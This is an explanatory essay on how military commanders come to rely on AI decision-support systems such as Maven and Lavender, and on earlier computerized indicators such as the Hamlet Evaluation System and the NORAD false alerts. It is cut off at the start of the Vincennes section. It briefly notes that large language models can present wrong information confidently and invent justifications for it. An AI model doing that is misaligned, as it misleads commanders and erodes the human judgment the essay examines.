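# How commanders come to depend on AI for intelligence, plans and operational pictures

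## What does a commander's staff do, and what changes when software does it?

In all but the smallest units, a military commander works through a headquarters staff of officers responsible for areas such as intelligence, operations, supply, engineering and communications. Staff work is what these officers do for the commander before and after a decision: they collect information, work out what it means, make calculations, draw up plans and write the orders. Some US Army division headquarters have more than 580 posts, according to the Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on planning in large-scale combat, although the cell that plans furthest ahead has only nine.

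Armed forces now give a growing part of this work to AI decision-support systems, software that collects and interprets data and offers findings or options to a person who decides. Commanders keep the right to decide, but they base their decisions on what their staffs show them. If software produces much of that material, it can shape a decision that no one has delegated to it.

Some of that shift came before AI. Vego (2018) points out in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process* that commanders traditionally made combat decisions from their own estimate of the situation. The staff now does much of that estimating.

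### The picture and the estimates

In an invented example, a brigade of a few thousand soldiers is ordered to cross a river within 48 hours and hold the far bank. Two crossing sites look possible, one in the north and one in the south. Drone video shows armored vehicles in the trees opposite the northern site. A radio intercept places an enemy company somewhere within five kilometers of that site. A prisoner insists that the company left last night.

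Intelligence fusion means combining such reports, from many sensors and sources, into one assessment of what is where. Here the assessment might be "one company, probably still opposite the northern site". It then goes onto the common operational picture, the shared display of friendly forces, enemy forces and terrain that the whole headquarters uses. The display shows the company as a red symbol, and users don't see the prisoner's story unless they look for it.

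Each part of the staff also keeps a staff estimate (the Army calls it a "running estimate"), a continuously updated judgment of what is possible and at what risk. The engineers might estimate that the brigade has enough bridging for one site but not for two. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) illustrates how a staff reaches such a judgment with an example about fuel. A brigade has 200,000 gallons on hand. From that fact, the staff deduces that the brigade can maneuver for only another 24 hours. It then recommends requesting 400,000 gallons more and setting a line beyond which the brigade will not advance, in case the fuel fails to arrive.

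The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025), written by people who coach division staffs in exercises, recommends that commanders mostly see the conclusions of their staff's work. It says commanders often leave meetings without the knowledge they need because staffs read out raw numbers instead of explaining what they mean. If two, four and three make nine, it says, the staff should brief the nine, but be able to show their work when the commander asks so that others can check it. So even in a headquarters without AI, the commander's view is narrow by design, and the protection against a wrong answer is an officer in the room who can show how the staff reached it.

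A course of action is one candidate plan for carrying out a mission, which the staff presents to the commander to compare with others. For example, the brigade might cross in the north, cross in the south, or make a show of force in the north while crossing in the south.

### From mission to order in seven steps

The US Army turns information into orders through a seven-step process called the military decision-making process. The steps have been in the same order since at least 1997, when the Army's *Staff Organization and Operations* printed them on its cover. Other armies use similar processes.

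*Receipt of mission.* The staff alerts the planners, gathers maps and the higher headquarters' order, updates its estimates and sends subordinate units a first warning order. The commander decides how to use the available time and whether to run the full process or a shortened one. As a rule, subordinate units get at least two-thirds of the time for their own preparation, which leaves the brigade staff at most 16 of its 48 hours.

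During mission analysis, the staff studies the enemy and the terrain, lists the tasks that the order states or implies, looks for shortages, and writes down facts, assumptions and risks. If the mission is a river crossing and there is no bridging, this is the time to ask higher headquarters for bridging or a different mission. The commander then approves statements of the problem and the mission, a short list of the information that matters most, and the criteria for judging plans later. The commander also issues an intent, which states the operation's purpose and how it should end, and guidance that can name courses of action to examine and rule out others.

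Much of the eventual decision is made while the staff is still analyzing the problem, before anyone presents a plan. "How the problem is formulated leads to particular solutions," the U.S. Army tells its staffs, and it describes the analysis of enemy and terrain as the fundamental assumption under the rest of the plan. Planners may treat an assumption as a fact if it is likely to be true and they cannot continue without it. They could easily treat "the company is still opposite the northern site" as a fact on these grounds. In *MDMP & Risk*, Barton (2025), an Army major, recalls two commanders who harshly criticized their staffs for presenting the problem statement as a formality. Barton argues that the commanders were right, because the problem statement, the first risk estimate and the evaluation criteria all list the same dangers in different formats. If so, a danger the staff omits will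 be missing from all three, and the later steps are unlikely to catch it.

In course of action development, the staff compares the strength of the two sides, generates options, assigns forces to them and sketches each one on a map. It keeps only plans that are feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from one another. The commander can set the number and type of plans, and may ask for just one if time is very short. The staff then briefs its plans to the commander, who selects which to take further. A plan to cross at both sites at once would not reach the commander, because the engineers' estimate makes it infeasible. Whoever filters the plans has what political scientists call agenda control, the power that selecting the options gives over whoever chooses among them.

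In *course of action analysis*, or wargaming, staff officers play out each plan in turns against the enemy's likely reactions. The commander decides little at this point, but the game produces a list of decisions that may come later, such as committing the reserve if an enemy counterattack arrives before a bridge is finished. Barton recommends checking every critical assumption at the end of each turn. In practice, staffs often skip the game. Trainers at division exercises told the U.S. Army that plans tend to go straight from development to targeting, partly because planners get only one working meeting a day. Any comparison between software and human planning should use what staffs actually do as the baseline, not the full process in the manual.

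In *course of action comparison*, the staff scores the plans against the criteria that the commander approved during mission analysis. They usually use a table, with weights that the chief of staff or another senior planner proposes and the commander can adjust. The criteria have to be measurable. In the Army's sample set, fewer than 136 expected casualties is an advantage and more is a disadvantage. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, expects AI to speed up planning and supply more options, but warns against relying too heavily on quantities, which leave out morale and much else that decides battles. The scoring table already has this weakness when people fill it in.

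During course of action approval, the staff recommends a plan. The commander can accept it, change it, choose another, or reject all the plans and have the staff develop new ones.

*Orders production.* The staff turns the approved plan into a written order, which the commander checks and signs. Once fighting starts, the cycle repeats every day or so. The planners brief an update, the commander approves it, and the staff issues a short order amending the existing one.

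Some commanders can reach a view without going through all seven steps. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced commanders often recognize a situation as similar to one they have met before, think of a single plan and run through it in their heads. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares this habit with the seven-step process and notes that it fails when the new situation differs from the familiar one in an important way that is hard to see. The habit does give commanders a plan of their own to check the staff's recommendation against.

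### What the software can take over

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, define an AI decision-support system by six functions. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. By their definition a system performs all six, so a chatbot that only drafts plans would not qualify. Applied to the river crossing and the Army's seven steps, their list comes out like this:

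| Function | What the software does | In the river crossing | Steps it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of all kinds and connects them in one constantly updated knowledge base | Drone video, intercepts, river levels, fuel reports, the higher headquarters' order | Receipt of mission, mission analysis |
| Generate | Produces findings and suggestions for a particular user | A warning that the lead battalion will run short of fuel, with ways to resupply it | Mission analysis; development, analysis and comparison of plans |
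| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | An engineer's screen with bridging and bank conditions at each site | All, above all the briefings |
| Automate | Carries out many of the steps that follow a decision | A draft of the crossing order | Orders production |
| Share | Gives other authorized users the same knowledge base, filtered where necessary | One map for the brigade, its battalions and the division | All |
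| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Fire missions sent straight to the artillery's computers | Orders production and execution |

The six do not include approval or the commander's intent, but software could do at least part of everything else in the process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco judge that how soon it can do so depends more on data than on programming, because much of what a system would need is in slides and home-made spreadsheets in individual units.

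Software can save a staff a great deal of labor. In 2022 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think similar savings are possible in ammunition resupply. Today planners forecast demand, collect stock reports from the firing units (which have a reputation for being incomplete and wrong), write an order by hand and arrange the transport. An extended system could keep an up-to-the-minute draft order ready to review and send whenever the commander decides.

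That would be a real improvement on late and faulty spreadsheets. It also changes the commander's role to approving a draft that is always ready, while fewer people on the staff have worked through the figures and can explain them. The rule that staff members must be able to show their work assumes that they did the work themselves.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have a vocabulary for this. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a superior and a subordinate both try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability $E$ and the subordinate with probability $e$. A superior who has learned the facts picks the project she prefers. A superior who has not learned them does best to accept whatever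 an informed subordinate proposes, because overruling him blindly would probably make things worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability $(1-E)e$, although the superior could overrule him every time. Her expected payoff is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $B$ is the value to her of her best project, $\alpha$ is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favorite, and $g_P(E)$ is what it costs her to learn.

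Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subordinate is informed 90% of the time and $\alpha$ is 0.8. If the superior informs herself about half of her decisions, the subordinate has real authority over 45% of them, and she gets 86% of the best possible value, before subtracting the effort of informing herself. If overload means she can inform herself about only one decision in twenty, the subordinate's share rises to about 86%, while the value she gets falls only to 73%. Her control falls much faster than her results, which may be why people in her position tolerate the loss. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the causes, and both are normal in a headquarters at war. They also observe that company directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report usually have to rubber-stamp it. A commander who first engages at the approval briefing is in much the same position.

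The model fits software imperfectly. Its subordinate has interests of his own, such as a career. A program has none, so a low $\alpha$ would have to come from a gap between what the commander wants and what the developers built the system to optimize, or from data that do not match the battlefield. The second mismatch seems more serious. When the model's subordinate has learned nothing, he admits it and recommends nothing. A proposal from him is therefore a sign of knowledge, which is why deferring to him makes sense. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, give no such assurance. Another CSET report warns that they can present wrong information confidently and make up justifications for it.

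Commanders can also misjudge advice even when they have time to examine it. They may show automation bias, which means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants, either by following its wrong advice or by missing what it fails to flag. They may show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice when they should have followed it. They may also anchor on the first answer they see, so that it influences all their later judgments.

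Approval becomes ratification when the commander formally approves what the system has framed without adding independent judgment. In a substantive decision, the commander understands the choice, could have made it otherwise, and would have changed it for good reasons. Suppose the brigade's system recommends the southern site. One commander asks why the northern site scored worse, hears about the prisoner, and keeps a workable northern plan in reserve before approving. Another sees a ranked list with the southern site on top and has 20 minutes left to decide. Both sign the same order, so telling the approvals apart requires knowing what happened in the 16 hours before.

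## Which AI systems already build the picture that commanders see?

The best-documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. By early 2026 every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs American operations in a region or in a field such as space) had licenses for it. Ukraine, Israel and NATO also use similar software, and China is experimenting with it. The systems differ a lot, but all of them do some of the work that puts a red symbol on the river-crossing brigade's map, and at each stage of that work someone has made a choice that the map doesn't show.

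### From sensor to symbol

Building the picture starts with ingestion, or taking in data. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to Maven in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research center. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led the project, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it, so the gain is large. But a map that draws on 179 feeds may look much the same after three of them stop. An empty area can mean that no enemy is there, that no sensor covers it, or that the report is an hour late. What a prisoner tells an interrogator may never enter the system if it is only written in a notebook.

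In the next step, detection, computer-vision models (programs trained on large numbers of images) search video and satellite pictures for objects such as vehicles. A model scores each possible object, and the software marks only those that pass a threshold. Maven marks them with a yellow box. A low threshold covers the screen with boxes, but raising it leaves doubtful objects unmarked, with no sign to the viewer that the model scored them.

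Maven's first models analyzed each frame of video separately, so their detections flickered on and off. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, described this to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The flicker distracted the operators, but it also showed them that the detections were uncertain, which a steady box would have hidden. The team also had to choose between marking people with a box and with a solid blob, which might cover a weapon on someone's shoulder.

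Conditions affect accuracy as much as settings do. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, reports in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that snow, dense foliage and decoys all hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. Soldiers in one Army exercise noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and the developers improved it, but those soldiers were working beside the engineers and most commanders don't.

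The software must then determine which reports concern the same object. Suppose a drone films a tank at noon, and ten minutes later a radar picks up a vehicle two kilometers away. A common method is to calculate how far the tank could have moved, allow for sensor error, and join the reports if the second lies within reach. If the designers assumed that tanks move at up to 20 kilometers an hour, the tank could have covered 3.3 kilometers, and the map shows one vehicle. If they assumed 10, it could have covered only 1.7, and (leaving sensor error aside) the map shows two. The commander doesn't see which speed was assumed. An enemy vehicle can be missing from the map because the software wrongly joined two reports, or appear twice because it failed to join them.

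Matched reports usually raise the confidence score attached to the symbol. This is reasonable if the reports' errors are independent, as they usually are for a radio intercept and a drone video. Two summaries of the same video are not independent, but they may look like two sources once one system has merged them. The score is also ambiguous, because "80%" could be a model's raw score, the share of similar detections that proved right in testing, or an analyst's opinion.

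Once a Maven user has picked a target, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons to strike it and ranks them. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The ranking depends on how much weight each factor gets. If time to strike gets the most weight, the nearest aircraft ranks first, even if one ten minutes further away carries a smaller bomb.

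Finally, Maven can restrict data and change the display based on the user's role and security clearance (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that systems like it can redact what they share and choose what to send first when a user's connection is slow. Two commanders using the same common operational picture may therefore see different symbols on the same hill. Some filtering is unavoidable because nobody could read 179 feeds. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, observes that complex systems have increasingly shielded people from large amounts of data, partly by design. But a map can look complete to a commander even when something important has been filtered out.

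### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts when the thing it looks for is rare. Imagine an area with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. A detector finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags only 2% of the others. It gives 90 true alerts. But 2% of 9,900 is 198, so it also gives 198 false ones. Of the 288 alerts, 31% are right:

$$P(\text{military}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{0.90\times 0.01}{0.90\times 0.01+0.02\times 0.99}\approx 0.31$$

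The 0.01 is the base rate, the share of all vehicles that are military, and it depends on the area, not the software. In an area where 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are military, the same detector gives 900 true alerts and 180 false ones, so 83% of its alerts are right. The screen may look the same in both areas, so a commander who learned to trust the alerts on an armored front could be badly wrong to trust them in a city, where a smaller share of the vehicles are military.

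A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more military vehicles. Suppose it cuts false alarms to 0.2% of civilian vehicles, but the detector finds only 70% of the military ones. About 78% of the alerts are then right, and 30 military vehicles are missing from the map instead of 10. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many missed enemy vehicles to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms, and that seems like a commander's decision.

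A second look can help more. If the detector examines every flagged vehicle again and its errors are independent, 81 true alerts and only about four false ones remain, so 95% are correct. But the second look adds almost nothing if the detector misidentifies the same farm machine both times.

This arithmetic may explain why accounts of early Maven differ so much. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relayed a figure of about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Both could be true if the 80% was the share of real objects that the software found and the other figure was the share of its alerts that were false, so an accuracy figure is of little use to commanders unless they know what it is a percentage of.

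### Maven from 2017 to 2026

Project Maven began as an attempt to review drone video that nobody had time to watch. For $120,000, a startup trained a model on unclassified footage to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

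The Maven team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people, Manson told Hendrix. The special operators who received the software in December 2017 found it useless and disconnected it. The project then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work among them, and they gradually tried the software again with different settings. During a live raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. Some of Maven's own doubters began to change their minds.

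At first, Maven's detections appeared inside the video software operators already had. That changed after 2018, when Google, an early supplier, decided not to renew its contract because its employees protested. Palantir developed a single screen that combined the video, the detections, other intelligence and a map. This became the Maven Smart System, which produced the picture itself instead of adding detections to video in other software.

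The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice, first tested Maven in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, and the corps and the developers then improved the system in 90-day rounds timed to fit the Scarlet Dragon exercises. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to find Russian targets and passed them to the Ukrainians as "points of interest". Kraus reports that it shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The information about each point often included the elevation, the time and a slightly imprecise location.

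One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This single recollection doesn't prove that the checks were poor, since an experienced analyst can recognize a tank very quickly. But a commander further up would see that a person had validated the target, and not whether the validation took two seconds or ten minutes.

Maven had about 20,000 users in 2025. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) cites a Pentagon official who said the number rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, as the United States fought a war with Iran in which the system helped to speed up targeting. In March the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart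 System account access* that the Marine Corps expanded its Maven licenses on October 1.

The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), so a headquarters that once compared several screens, however awkwardly, may now have only one to work from.

Maven also used Claude, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic, into 2026, until a dispute over the terms of use led the government to order its removal. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that such models can process thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. This could be very valuable because no analyst can hold thousands of detections in mind, but it also means that a commander may read a summary of detections that no person has looked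 at together.

### Did 20 people really do the work of 2,000?

Most accounts of Maven make a comparison with Iraq in 2003. Probasco made a narrower claim in 2024, that the XVIII Airborne Corps had shown it could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff.

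The count of 20 covers the members of a cell, while the 2,000 seem to include people who supported one. Targeting still needs that support. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Central Command's intelligence staff maintain a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of schools and hospitals that forces must not strike, while other specialists match weapons to targets. A count of 20 may leave out such people, and it omits the engineers, who came from at least 21 companies.

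The settings also differ. The 2003 cell worked in a war against an enemy who hid and shot back, while the Scarlet Dragon exercises start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Performance in this comparison seems to mean mostly speed and volume. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps during part of the development, judged progress by targeting efficiency. Probasco gives no rate of wrong targets or civilian deaths for either cell, so the comparison cannot show that the 20 people made equally good decisions.

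Maven probably saves a lot of labor. Even if a fair count showed 200 people doing the work of 2,000, that would be a large saving. But claims about Maven have tended to grow as people repeat them. In 2024 Probasco said Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. A year later, Airwars reports, the director of the agency then running much of Maven said the system could already do this.

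### Ukraine, Israel, NATO and China

Outsiders know less about the other systems. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that it is often hard to establish which technologies a system contains, and harder to identify AI's role in a particular use of force.

Ukraine's Delta is a shared digital map that combines drone video, satellite images and reports from units. It is closer than the other foreign systems to a common operational picture in the ordinary sense. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco classify both Delta and Maven as AI decision-support systems, which armed forces have so far used mostly for targeting.

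Israel's two best-known systems suggest targets for attack. The Gospel suggests mainly buildings, and does so quickly enough that Israeli officers have compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Lavender suggests people, and at one stage of the war in Gaza it identified 37,000 potential targets by their apparent links to Hamas, according to Airwars.

Accounts differ on how carefully people reviewed Lavender's output. One Israeli intelligence officer told journalists he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human" beyond a stamp of approval. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. In a statement to *The Guardian* in April 2024, the Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target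 independently.

The officer described what he did at one stage of the war, while the military described what its rules require. Both accounts can be true if analysts broke the rules or if a very short look counted as an examination. Records of how long each file stayed open and how often reviewers rejected a name would largely settle the question, but Israel has not published any.

NATO bought its own version of Maven in spring 2025, and some of its members had already taken part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. The filtering problem is acute for allies because American law and policy limit what US forces may show them. Maven includes a tool that uses a language model to help track those rules and automatically sends partners whatever they are allowed to see. This could speed up a notoriously slow process, but it could also leave an allied commander with gaps in the picture that nobody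 on the allied staff knows about.

There is little public evidence about Chinese commanders' use of AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Chinese experiments with decision-support systems at both the strategic and the tactical level, but these do not show that Chinese commanders depend on such systems as American commanders now do. When Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI in war, the official replied that it is very difficult to know what is in an enemy's mind.

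### Barisha and Somalia

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November 2026 by Airwars and the news site The Intercept, examines Maven's early use. It opens with the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 meters away that human observers had missed. US forces judged that the vehicle showed hostile intent, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

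The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. If Barakat's account is right, the error was in judging the vehicle to be a threat, and the software is not known to have made that judgment. But by detecting the vehicle, it gave the commander an urgent decision to make in the middle of a raid, with little information about who was inside. Maven's supporters count a similar detection, of the person in the bushes in Somalia, as a breakthrough.

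For Somalia, the study compares Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

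At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly two-thirds of the rise corresponds to the larger number of strikes, and the rest to more deaths per strike.

Maven could have contributed to both, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. But shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. At about the same time, his administration loosened a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, and allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes. Those changes alone could have produced the whole increase. The operators also had Maven disconnected for some of the second period. The records are imperfect too, because the organization gathering much of the information changed during the second period. Another organization originally gathered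 much of it for the years before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*.

The study shows that civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, which counts against the claim that the software made strikes safer there. But it cannot show that Maven caused the rise, or rule out that deaths would have risen even further without it. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm.

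To establish cause, researchers would need to know which strikes relied on Maven's detections and compare them with other strikes under the same rules. The military may not have that information. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication AI had been used at any point in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes its technology chief had described.

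## How did computerized indicators mislead commanders before modern AI?

Commanders acted on false pictures even from older computer systems that had no machine learning, some of which only added up reports or passed numbers along. Outsiders know much more about these systems than about Maven, because a ship's computers kept tapes, Congress investigated, or researchers went into the field to check the figures.

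### Grading the hamlets of South Vietnam

In January 1967 the US mission in South Vietnam introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System, a monthly computerized survey of pacification, the effort to protect rural people and win them over to the government. The war had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted another way to measure progress.

More than 250 American district advisors filled in the survey, each covering an average of 37 hamlets. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured progress in Vietnam, describes a worksheet of 18 indicators graded from A (best) to E (worst). Half concerned security, such as guerrilla attacks, and half concerned development, such as schools and clinics. Computers then combined the grades into one rating for each hamlet.

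That rating could hide large differences between hamlets. If A counts as 5 and E as 1, a hamlet with a D on all nine security indicators and a B on all nine development indicators would average 3, or a C. A hamlet with a C on everything would get the same rating, although it has better security and worse development.

The computers also combined the hamlet data into figures for villages, districts, provinces, regions and the whole country, as the *HES70 Technical Documentation* explains. Newspapers reported the share of the population living in "relatively secure" areas, which could rise without any place becoming safer. Suppose half of a district's 10,000 people live in secure hamlets. If 2,000 of the others flee the fighting to those hamlets and advisors count them there, the secure share rises from 50% to 70%. *Computing Counterinsurgency*, a study of the system as a database, finds that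 the system could not adequately capture refugee movements, and that policymakers and the military embraced only highly aggregated results.

The Army commissioned a field test in 1967, reported in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968). Vietnamese students interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets, and analysts converted the answers into grades. The advisors' ratings accounted for about 12% of the variation in the hamlet chiefs' grades (a correlation of 0.35) and only about 0.5% of the variation in the villagers' (0.07). On security alone, the advisors' ratings matched the chiefs' better, accounting for about 28% of the variation (0.53).

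Pool and colleagues nevertheless called the system "basically sound", partly because most ratings fell within one letter grade of each other. Advisors' and villagers' ratings were that close in 69% of hamlets, but by the study's own calculation, chance would have produced 67%. Where the gap was wider, the advisor was more optimistic in 31 hamlets and more pessimistic in two.

Weaknesses in the test may have made the advisors look worse than they were. Villagers could speak to only 16 of the survey's 35 topics. The interviewers also couldn't enter the most dangerous hamlets, and leaving out one end of a scale tends to lower a correlation. So the villagers' answers don't prove the advisors were wrong, but they give little reason to believe the advisors were right.

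The study's main defense was that a constant bias doesn't distort a trend. If advisors are always half a grade too hopeful, an improvement of half a grade is still real. This holds only if the bias stays constant, and advisors had a reason to avoid downgrades. Daddis describes a lieutenant who lowered his hamlets' security ratings after the enemy destroyed a South Vietnamese platoon nearby, and then had to justify himself to several colonels. Another advisor said it might be "a long time in hell" before he downgraded a hamlet again.

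Pool's team found no sign of inflated ratings, and only one of the 40 advisors it interviewed said that his superior's likely reaction affected his grades. Both accounts could be true, because an advisor who leaves a rating unchanged when things get worse hasn't inflated it but has still kept the decline out of the trend. In the provinces the study tabulated, the average monthly number of upgrades was more than five times that of downgrades. Real progress could explain this, but so could missing downgrades, which Pool's team admitted it could not rule out.

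Commanders knew about the problem. After a briefing on the system in May 1967, General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, wrote in his journal that reports had again been distorted "on the optimistic side". His headquarters kept publicizing gains before confirming the data. At his conferences, the progress briefing alone included 65 charts, and the briefer recalled that no senior general took more interest in one indicator than another. In November, Westmoreland and the US ambassador used charts from the same headquarters to brief President Johnson, according to the CIA's *Vietnam Statistics Sep-Dec 67* (1967).

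About ten weeks later, communist forces attacked cities and towns across the country in the Tet offensive. The Press' *Control Of 1.1m Civilians Lost* (1968) reported that the official share of people in relatively secure areas fell from 67.3% in early January to 61% by April. That is a modest drop for an offensive that turned much of American opinion against the war. It was a mistake to treat the survey as a measure of the whole war, since it graded hamlets and could hardly be expected to predict attacks on cities.

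Robert Komer, who ran the pacification program, thought it essential to know whether people were coming over to the government's side, but the worksheet gave advisors little room to record that. Staff officers at regional headquarters told Pool's team that they didn't trust the ratings, and the Nixon White House later found them vague and ambiguous, according to Hunt, in *New Directions*.

The data had some value. Decades later, *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used them and found that killings of civilians depended on how firmly each side controlled an area, a pattern that random grades would be unlikely to produce. Three-quarters of the generals who answered a postwar survey said the system had weaknesses but was about as good as anyone could devise.

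### Three false missile attacks

Westmoreland had months to question a rating, but officers watching for a nuclear attack had about 30 minutes between the launch of a Soviet land-based missile and its impact, and less if the missile came from a submarine.

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters, used satellites to detect the heat of rocket motors and radars to track the missiles themselves. Something that fools a heat sensor will usually not fool a radar. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater call this cross-check a critical feature of the design.

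On November 9, 1979, NORAD's computers showed a mass Soviet attack. Press reports blamed a training tape that someone had loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says the source was software under test that simulated a Soviet attack. The false attack must have looked convincing, since it was designed to resemble a real one. But the simulated data had entered through the computers, not the sensors, so when officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, they found no missiles. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

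The next alarm came from a single faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. On June 3, 1980, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. At 2:26 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officer called NORAD, where the screens showed no missiles. NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending, so its staff couldn't see the error.

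Strategic Air Command's crews started their bombers' engines anyway, because the duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of an attack. Within minutes, all the command posts had decided that the warning was false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they decided this because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

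The senators concluded that the human part of the system had worked, and the defense secretary, Harold Brown, likewise told President Carter that "human safeguards" would keep false warnings under control, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts. They were right, but the equipment helped, because the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD. An officer who had only NORAD's processed display would have had to judge a warning by whether its numbers looked odd and by telephoning others.

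Practice probably helped too, since officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, and none of the threats was an attack. The senators worried about the opposite danger, that officers might not cope with a real attack if stray data came before it.

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Its sensors had actually detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. Soviet ground radars later showed nothing, but Petrov had to report before they could confirm that no missiles were coming. The first check on the alarm was therefore his assumption about what an attack would look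 like. He was right, but the same assumption would have led him astray if an enemy had chosen to begin with a few missiles.

### What the Vincennes recorded

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

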